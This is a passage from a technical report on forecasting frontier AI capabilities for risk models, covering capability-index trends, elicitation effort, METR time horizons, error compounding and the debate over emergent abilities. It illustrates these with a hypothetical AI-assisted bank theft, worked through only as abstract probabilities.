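| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two methods with the best results both use the date to predict a measure of general capability, then use that measure to make the forecast. The gap between them is small and could be chance, given how few frontier models there are. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

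The date is a better starting point than computation because it reflects yearly improvements in algorithms and data as well as growth in computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates for different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. On their central estimate, better algorithms and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total rise of 0.55. The date is also public, whereas most leading developers no longer disclose how much computation they use.

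The release date predicts scores well only for frontier models, however. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all 38 models, strong and weak, directly from one variable, the error was 0.146 using the date and 0.102 using computation. A small, cheap model released tomorrow may be worse than last year's best. The method therefore forecasts the best model available at a given time, and a developer that has fallen behind its rivals would overestimate its own next model by using it. Using the date also requires assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue. Ho and colleagues mention, for example, that slower growth in computation could bend the trend downwards and that AI systems that speed up AI research could bend it upwards.

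### From a release date to a basic event

The theft from the first section shows how a forecaster could use such a trend. Suppose the forecaster wants the probability that criminals succeed at the theft's last step, moving the money out, with help from the best model released a year after GPT-5. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues estimate a trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On their scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. If the index score of 130 is for that version, one unit equals about 24 index points, and the trend is 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. The central forecast for the new model is then 163.

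That interval covers only the error in the trend, and a single model can land above or below the trend. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or 5 points, so the forecaster might allow 5 points either way. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 2.5 points in the trend and 5 points for the individual model make about 6 points. The forecast is therefore 157 to 169.

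The next step is to convert the score into a probability of success at a task. Suppose researchers have built a simulated payment system, and the success curve for getting money out of it has a midpoint of 164, plus or minus 4 points, and a steepness of 0.1. A model that scores 163 is one point short of the midpoint and succeeds with probability 0.48. The errors in the score and the midpoint together come to about 7 points, so the model could be anywhere from 8 points short of the midpoint to 6 points past it, which gives a probability of success between 0.31 and 0.65.

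No bank employee checks the transfer in the simulation, so the forecaster also needs the chance that a real bank lets it through. Suppose experts put this at 0.8, with a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The basic event then has a probability of 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.38. Combining the proportional errors in the same way gives a range of 0.23 to 0.53.

This wide range still has some use, because the same calculation for GPT-5 gives 0.16, which is below the bottom of the range. The forecaster can't say whether the probability will be a quarter or a half, but can say with some confidence that it will rise, and perhaps that it will more than double. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to start work on safeguards. The result still depends on the curve and the experts' range, both invented here, and on several things staying the same from one generation of models to the next.

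### Models that don't follow the family pattern

Extrapolation requires new model families to follow the old curves. Most of the families that Ruan and colleagues studied did, but Microsoft's Phi models did not. Microsoft trained them partly on text written by other AI models, and they scored unusually high for the computation used to train them. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, also began to help them at a lower level of computation than other families, but the benefit then grew more slowly.

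The standard benchmarks may also leave out a skill that the target task requires. Ruan and colleagues' forecast didn't match the actual trend on a task of writing words in a phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of their eight benchmarks measures anything similar. Forecasts about phishing calls could have the same problem, since the calls depend on skills that tests of mathematics and code hardly measure.

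Like Ho and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues had trouble with difficult tasks. On harder benchmarks, too few of the weaker models had usable scores, so they had to include stronger models in the fit. Owen had already run into the same problem.

Finally, a benchmark score can rise without any gain in ability if the questions leak into the training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. An unnoticed leak would place a model too high on the capability scale, and the forecaster would then overestimate its performance on tasks that hadn't leaked.

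### Elicitation effort

A benchmark score also depends on elicitation effort, the work testers put into getting a model's best performance through better tools, better prompts and extra computation. Pimpale and colleagues gave models a simple setup with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited them to 50 messages. With this setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%.

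That is a difference of 29 percentage points with the same model, more than three times the lowest error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for each benchmark where they had the data. The low-effort forecast used only results from their simple elicitation setup, while the high-effort forecast also included the best public results. For January 2026, they predicted a score on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low effort and 87% with high effort. They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with high effort, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and nearly two years later, in January 2028, with low effort. A later section compares these forecasts with what happened.

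On Cybench, the set of security puzzles that SaferAI used, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because far fewer people had tried to get good results on Cybench. If so, elicitation could still matter as much for hacking as for fixing bugs, and the lack of effort would be worrying because the benchmark is used in a risk model.

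The effect on a basic event can be large. A rise from 33% to 62.2% is an increase of 1.2 in log-odds, equivalent to 12 index points at a steepness of 0.1. Suppose the researchers tested the simulated payment system with a simple setup, but the criminals use one that helps them as much as the best system helped on SWE-bench Verified. Their probability of success would be 0.75 rather than 0.48. That is above the range of 0.31 to 0.65, which already allowed for errors in the trend, the individual model and the midpoint.

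The forecaster has to decide which attacker the tree describes and use scores that people obtained with a similar amount of effort, rather than always using the highest score. An amateur criminal may get no more out of a model than a simple test setup does, while a state's hackers may do better than any result on a public leaderboard. The best public results also come from teams with different tools, so a curve through them mixes progress in models with progress in tools.

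Ruan and colleagues offer a partial remedy by fitting a separate curve for each technique. They tested this on school mathematics problems, using chain-of-thought prompting and a method that samples five chains of reasoning and combines their answers. Results from weaker models accurately predicted how much each technique would help stronger ones. Chain-of-thought prompting helped more as models became more capable, so forecasters can't account for elicitation by adding the same number of points to every score. The remedy works only for techniques that already exist.

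### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Almost all the models in Pimpale and colleagues' data improved mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models also use more computation at inference, when they answer questions. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts leave this out and might therefore be too low.

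Ho and colleagues' data show evidence of such an error. If they had extended their trend in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, they would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. When they fit two straight lines to the whole record, the slope changes from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This method isn't very reliable, since it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that didn't contain one. But if the change was real, a forecast using the old slope would have been 8 index points too low after a year. At a steepness of 0.1, it would have underestimated the odds of success at a step by a factor of more than two.

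Defenders of extrapolation can reply that this was close to a worst case. A new way of training models had just appeared, and forecasts from the trend were still roughly right. They can also try to add the new kinds of computation to the equations, as some researchers have begun to do.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect regular gains from reinforcement learning. Its mathematical model covers a stage of training in which the AI increasingly chooses strategies that work, but no longer gets better at carrying out any particular one. At that stage, simple curves closely approximate the gains from extra computation, though only over a limited range. This supports extrapolating from one training run to a slightly larger one, but not to a much larger one.

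*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more success with game-playing agents, whose performance could be extrapolated reliably to as much as 100 times more computation. As with HumanEval, the choice of measure mattered. The agents' average score per game didn't rise smoothly, but their Elo rating rose linearly with the logarithm of computation. However, the agents only played games, and the training run that the study highlights used 10^19 FLOP. The smallest Llama 2 model used over 8,000 times as much, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to large language models. For language models, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes scaling as less universal in the training that follows pretraining, and notes that researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning has contributed to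 recent gains in reasoning.

Inference computation creates a different problem because users choose how much to spend on each question, whereas the developer pays for training once. The same model can therefore have different capability scores at different budgets. The simplest way to spend more is to try repeatedly, which succeeds if any attempt does. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails at a hard problem once will probably fail again.

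Polo and colleagues estimate a model's skills and show that a forecaster can use these estimates to predict how the model will behave with more inference computation. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) goes further in theory, using one set of equations in a simplified model to describe both training progress and the benefit of repeated attempts. None of this work yet provides a standard formula for predicting the next frontier model's capability score from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference computation.

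Until somebody produces one, a forecaster can at least state the inference budget behind each score and check that it suits the step in question. Criminals looking for a flaw in a copy of some software can let the model try a thousand times on their own computers, and only one attempt has to work. When they move stolen money, a few failed transfers may make the bank lock the account.

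## Extrapolating success curves over task length

The forecasts so far measure AI models in benchmark points, which mean little outside the benchmarks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. AI models are usually less likely to succeed at longer tasks. A forecaster who knows how long one step of a crime takes people, and how fast AI models are improving at long tasks, can use a short formula to estimate the probability that next year's model will succeed at that step.

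### From human time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate. The current set has 228 tasks, which take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. AI agents attempt each task several times, and software can score the results.

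METR fits a success curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve is the logistic function from the first section with the logarithm of task length in place of the capability score, and p falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by β ln 2, where β sets the curve's steepness.

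The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the longest 50% horizon, at 320 minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalysed METR's data and got a β of about 0.8 for that model, or 0.55 per doubling of task length. Its 80% horizon is then about 57 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

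### One year ahead

Suppose reaching the payment system, the second step of the theft in the first section, takes a skilled person eight hours. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 0.42 probability of success. To forecast the probability for the best model a year later, the forecaster has to extrapolate h. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

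The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend line. METR got about 196 days using models since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024. The table shows what each doubling time implies a year after Claude Opus 4.5, with the steepness fixed at 0.55. It also includes a 40-hour step, which is longer than any task in METR's set.

| Trend | Doubling time | 50% horizon | Success at 8-hour step | Success at 40-hour step |
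|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 itself | – | 5.3 hours | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| One year on, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| One year on, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| One year on, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The forecast horizons differ almost fivefold, but the probabilities for the eight-hour step range only from 0.67 to 0.87. The disagreement matters more for the 40-hour step, which Claude Opus 4.5 would usually fail.

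The best period to use isn't obvious. The longest includes years when developers trained models quite differently. The shortest reflects current methods but contains few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the doubling time over that period. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days on the newer set. The newer set lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured progress sped up even though the models hadn't changed.

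Holmes and Schmitt (2026) provide some support for the faster rates in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. They applied METR's formula to 50 problems from Project Euler, a mathematical programming website, and got a doubling time of about 75 days for the best models. Their human times are rough because the website measures them from when it publishes a problem, not from when someone starts working on it.

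The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which corresponds to a probability between 0.30 and 0.58 for the eight-hour step. The difference between those probabilities is slightly larger than the gain from a year of progress at the slowest of the three rates.

### The 16-hour ceiling

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26.

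Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how fragile such an estimate is. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the added successes because the logistic curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a steeper curve drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

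Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of that drop came from removing a few research tasks on which it did unusually well. Errors in the task lengths add further bias. METR estimates that 80% of its task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

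METR also found a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the correction should make the doubling times in the table slightly longer.

METR has warned since 8 May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning when it posted an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That model was still the latest entry in early September, when the page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October study of the software business, extrapolates METR's trend to 2,000-hour tasks but excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours from the fit.

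The ceiling matters less for a short step in a fault tree than for the trend itself. If a step takes a person two hours, the forecaster doesn't need to know whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 60. METR has many tasks that take about two hours, and the share that the model completes is a direct estimate of its success rate at that length.

### What a doubling time leaves out

News reports about time horizons usually give the doubling time, but that isn't enough to forecast success at a particular task. If s is the steepness per doubling, METR's formula becomes

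log-odds of success = s × log₂(h / t)

The task's length t stays the same from year to year, so

change in log-odds per year = s × doublings of h per year

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, tested 41 language models on text tasks derived from a US government catalogue of what people do at work. Workers with experience of each job reported how long the task would take and rated the models' answers. The study used over 60,000 ratings and counted an answer as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

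In these data, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or 0.081 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task the best models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or 4.4 times a year. Multiplying 0.081 by 4.4 gives a yearly gain of 0.36 in log-odds, which would raise a 60% success rate to 68%. The 2.7 months comes from a separate fit to the best models, whose curve is slightly steeper at 0.31 per tenfold increase. Using that slope, the yearly gain is 0.41, which would raise 60% to 69%. Both increases fall within the study's own estimate of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

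The next table compares this with METR's results, using the steepness for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Data | Steepness per doubling | Doubling time | Change in log-odds per year | A 60% success rate one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 0.55 | 196 days | 1.02 | 81% |
| METR, since 2024 | 0.55 | 89 days | 2.27 | 94% |
| Mertens and colleagues, best models | 0.093 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 69% |

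The second and third rows have nearly the same doubling time, yet one implies a gain of 34 points and the other a gain of 9. Even METR's slowest trend implies a larger gain than the faster doubling in the MIT data. On a nearly flat curve, a tiny rise in success moves the 50% point to much longer tasks, so the doubling time can be short even when success rates barely change. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to report the change in success rates.

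The identity also assumes that the steepness is the same across models. In Zhao's fits it ranges from 0.42 per doubling for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for GPT-5 on METR's older task set. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the fitted horizon more than doubled while the curve became flatter. As a result, the fitted probability of success on a 15-minute task fell from 0.92 to 0.91, though the newer model probably didn't get worse at short tasks. METR found that a single steepness for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate one for each, so much of the variation may be noise. A forecaster would do better to use a common value and test how much the forecast depends on it.

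Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relax another assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. If tasks get hardly any harder for AI over some range of lengths, a model could double its horizon there with little gain in ability. A single slope for the success curve would then be too steep for some increases in task length and too shallow for others.

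### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues call the two patterns crashing waves and rising tides. In the crashing-wave pattern, the curve is steep, and a model succeeds at nearly all tasks below some length and fails at nearly all tasks well above it. Progress moves this boundary towards longer tasks, so a job that AI couldn't do at all can quickly become routine. In the rising-tide pattern, the curve is flat, success rates for short and long tasks are similar, and progress raises them together by a few percentage points a year.

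METR's waves are more gradual than the name suggests. At a steepness of 0.55, success falls from 90% to 10% over about eight doublings of task length, for example from 10 minutes to over 40 hours. The success rate on a given task would take nearly two years to rise from 10% to 90% at 89 days per doubling, more than four years at 196 days, and over ten at the rate in the MIT data. Even in the fastest case, several generations of AI models would come out during that time, so a forecaster could watch the success rate rise.

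Nobody has fully explained the difference in steepness. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times their own figure. The individual frontier models in Zhao's fits are steeper still, at 1.4 to 2.6. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed the re-estimated slope. Workers may misjudge how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. The subject of the work doesn't explain much either, because jobs in computing and mathematics have a slope of 0.29 in the MIT data.

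The form of the tasks is a more likely cause. A METR task usually involves many actions on a computer, and a program checks whether the result works. In the MIT study, a prompt of about 150 words described the task and supplied all the information. The model then wrote one answer of up to 700 words. Real work that takes a week would involve finding that information, using other software and correcting mistakes. Shortening the task to fit the survey may have removed the parts that make long tasks hard for AI. A rater may also accept a report with a small mistake, while a small mistake can stop a program from running.

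The theft involves both kinds of task. Reaching the payment system resembles METR's tasks, since the criminals either get access or they don't, and an early mistake can ruin hours of work. METR's human times also suit this step quite well, because the people it timed had never seen the task's files, much as an intruder initially knows little about the company's network. The forged invoice is closer to the MIT tasks because it is a short document that one person reads and accepts or rejects. But the MIT raters judged whether an answer was useful, not whether it would deceive a suspicious clerk.

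A forecaster should therefore use different curves for different steps. On the evidence so far, a new model would improve the criminals' chances at an intrusion much more than their chances with an invoice. A later section covers how those differences propagate through the gates.

Other steps may fit neither curve. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. If the criminals could move money only by clicking through a bank's website, a five-hour horizon might shrink to a few minutes. The time a task takes humans can also fail as a measure of difficulty. On a set of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with the model's success rate. Trends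 for a single field avoid some of these problems. A later section covers the UK AI Security Institute's trend for cyber tasks.

The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one task. METR doesn't treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could work on them in parallel. Checking a thousand companies for weak passwords is likewise a short task repeated a thousand times, and in a fault tree it belongs under an OR gate.

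### What a long task does to an error rate

One simple explanation for why success falls with task length is that a longer task has more steps, and a serious mistake at any step ruins it. If each step has probability ε of such a mistake, and mistakes are independent, a model completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. The model's 50% horizon, the length at which this probability falls to one half, is about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, from 69 steps at a 1% error rate to 138 at 0.5%. The exponential growth in METR's charts could come from a small error rate that halves at regular intervals.

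Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that progress in the long run looks different depending on the measure. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between the best models and cheaper ones must eventually close on any fixed task. A horizon has no such limit, so the best models can keep a lead on that measure indefinitely.

The probability of a basic event is a success rate. Once a model completes a step 95% of the time, further doublings of its time horizon can add at most five percentage points. The extra ability would mostly show up in longer and more ambitious crimes, which the tree may not include.

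Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human explained METR's early data well. Under this pattern, a model with a half-life of four hours would complete half of four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and an eighth of twelve-hour tasks. Holmes and Schmitt found moderate support for the same pattern on their mathematics problems.

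If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. The actual figure is about 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10% for Claude Opus 4.6. Later analysts therefore fitted more flexible curves, and Ord changed his mind, concluding in February 2026 that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that survived the first few hours of an attack would become less and less likely to fail, and the later steps in a fault tree should have higher probabilities of success than the earlier ones.

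### Why one curve can't settle the question

Zhao proved in November 2026 that METR's curves can't support Ord's conclusion. The curves are fitted across separate tasks of different lengths, so they don't show how the failure rate changes during a single task.

Suppose half of all tasks suit a model, which has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of those tasks and a 30% chance for each hour of the rest. These chances stay constant throughout a task. The model completes 60% of one-hour tasks (the average of 90% and 30%), 45% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 9%) and 38% of three-hour tasks. An analyst who assumed that all tasks were alike would calculate a 40% risk of failure in the first hour, 25% in the second and 16% in the third. The risk appears to fall only because most of the successes at longer tasks come from the half that suits the model.

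METR reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest.

Repeated attempts provide the missing information. In the example, the model succeeds at the same one-hour task twice in a row with probability 0.45, the average of 0.9² and 0.3². That equals its success rate on two-hour tasks. The two probabilities are equal for any mixture of constant failure rates, because two separate hours at a constant rate are as risky as two consecutive ones. If the failure rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successes at a one-hour task are more likely than one success at a two-hour task. They are then as likely as one success at a task somewhat shorter than two hours. If the failure rate falls, the equivalent task is longer than two hours.

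Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence that any model had a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models on the older task set, the results suggested a rising rate. GPT-5's chance of succeeding twice at a task matched its chance of succeeding once at a task only about 1.2 times as long. The evidence for a rising rate is weaker on the newer task set. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

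The test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also treats the first hour of a two-hour task as equivalent to a one-hour task. A rising failure rate could mean that mistakes accumulate as an agent works, or only that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time humans need to complete them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at different points.

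### Dividing a harm into steps

This affects how an analyst should divide a long path to harm. Suppose the eight-hour intrusion consists of four two-hour steps. METR's formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 0.69 probability of success at a two-hour task, and combining four such steps in an AND gate gives 0.22. The same formula gives 0.42 for a single eight-hour task. Dividing the path into steps nearly halves the estimate, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the attack.

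The discrepancy arises because the steps aren't independent, so the AND gate needs conditional probabilities. An agent that completes the first step is probably on a network it can handle, so its chance of completing the second is above 0.69. The conditional probabilities would have to average about 0.8 per step to match the eight-hour figure. The curve doesn't show how the probability varies across the four steps. If mistakes accumulate, the last step should have a lower probability than the first, and a defender deciding which step to block would want to know that.

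Testers could find out by running an agent many times on a simulated network, such as the 32-step one that Anterola and colleagues used, and recording how far it gets each time. Without such data, an analyst can do the calculation both ways and treat the difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

Criminals may also divide the work themselves. If they check the agent's progress every two hours and rerun a failed step once, the probability of success per step rises from 0.69 to 0.90, and the probability for the whole path rises to 0.66, assuming the second attempt is independent of the first. The 0.66 is probably too high, because a second attempt helps mainly with steps at which the model sometimes succeeds.

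## The case that abilities can arrive abruptly

The forecasts in the last two sections extend trends in existing models' results. That works for a step at which today's models sometimes succeed. If they always fail, there is no trend to extend yet, and people who distrust extrapolation argue that the next model could start succeeding without warning. They can point to cases where this seems to have happened.

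### Abilities that smaller models did not foretell

Three-digit addition is the best-known case. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected published results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. No model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1% of the sums right, so testing only those models would have shown almost no improvement with size. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

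Training loss doesn't help predict such a change, because it averages over everything a model might write, and addition is a tiny part of that. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day's weather. They found similar jumps elsewhere, including in Google's programming models. These barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but then doubling the size raised the share of their programs that worked from 6% to 13%.

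*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of the paper's examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the model's design might be the reason and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much computation, and it did better than guessing, which showed that a larger model was enough.

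Techniques for using models can also be emergent. In the results that Wei and colleagues reviewed, asking a model to reason step by step helped only above roughly 10^23 FLOP of training computation. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion. A tester who had tried either technique only on small models would have dismissed it. But other researchers soon got smaller models of a different type to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Better data or a new training method can lower it, so a threshold measured on one family of models is a poor guide to the next.

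### Skills that a model learns one at a time

Loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly if a model learns its skills in separate units. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call these units quanta. A unit might be a fact or a method of calculation, and at any time the model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most useful units first. If k is a unit's place in that order, the share of text it helps to predict is

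p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned n units, the loss it could still get rid of is proportional to n^(−α), which is a smooth curve like those that researchers observe. Learning unit k removes only about α/k of that remaining loss. With α = 0.4, the thousandth unit removes 0.04% of it. Nobody watching the loss would notice, even if criminals had been waiting for exactly that skill.

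Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small neural networks on 500 kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle was a string of 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. It was not given their positions. Some kinds of puzzle came up far more often than others. As network size or the amount of data increased, the overall loss fell smoothly. On each kind of puzzle, though, networks went from failing to succeeding at a certain scale.

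The researchers had built those puzzles to fit the theory, so the results on real text matter more. They measured how well a series of public language models called Pythia predicted about 10 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models work with. For some tokens, predictions improved at one model size. More often, they improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token draws on several units, each of which helps a little. If that is the usual pattern, most abilities should improve gradually. A step in a crime could still be an exception if it requires several skills at once, because criminals would have to wait until a model had all of them.

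Later work has found gaps in the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, argues that whether skills are separate depends on the data. His mathematical model links situations that call for the same behaviour. If there are few links, the data break up into many separate tasks, as Michaud and colleagues suppose. Above a critical density of links, a single connected structure dominates, and a neural network improves by approximating that structure ever more finely. Brill tested this only on artificial data, so it is still unclear which description fits the text that language models learn from.

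### Long tasks turn small gains into large ones

Success on long tasks can also rise quickly without any sudden learning, because errors compound. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right with probability 0.90 completes them all 12% of the time. At 0.99 per step, that rises to 82%.

The next table shows what a tester would see if success at each step followed the logistic curve from the first section, with a midpoint of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. Each row is about nine months after the one above it, based on the earlier estimate of about 13 index points a year.

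| Capability score | Success at one step | Success at all 20 steps | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 170 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 180 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 38 |
| 190 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 70 |

A tester who recorded only complete successes would probably see none from the first two models and have nothing to extrapolate, even though the second model would get nearly three quarters of the individual steps right. The success rate then rises steeply, but it takes a year and a half to go from 8% to 70%, so someone who kept testing would notice the rise. Real steps aren't independent, as the previous section explained, which probably makes the rise gentler than in the table.

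### The objection that scoring creates the jump

In 2023, three Stanford researchers used this arithmetic to argue that most emergent abilities aren't real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model's probability p of getting one token right, which rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has L tokens and the scoring requires all of them to be correct, then

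accuracy ≈ p^L

If the tester counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about

L × (1 − p)

A five-token answer is correct only if every token is right. If p, the probability of getting each token right, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 over successive models, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The two improvements in p are equal, but the second looks three times as large when measured by accuracy.

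Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, using four models from the GPT-3 family. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be changed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got complete answers right. It had scored zero earlier because the test had too few questions to detect rare successes.

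The researchers couldn't run most of the other models for which people had claimed emergent abilities, so they looked at how those claims had been scored. BIG-Bench, the large collection of tasks that Owen used in his forecasts, has 39 preferred scoring methods. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two of them, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other giving each multiple-choice answer full marks or none. For Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, the researchers replaced the multiple-choice mark with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives the correct option. The jumps disappeared there too. They also made image-processing networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a sufficiently harsh score.

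Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought the scoring explanation was incomplete, because they couldn't predict from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise.

### When the harm is all-or-nothing

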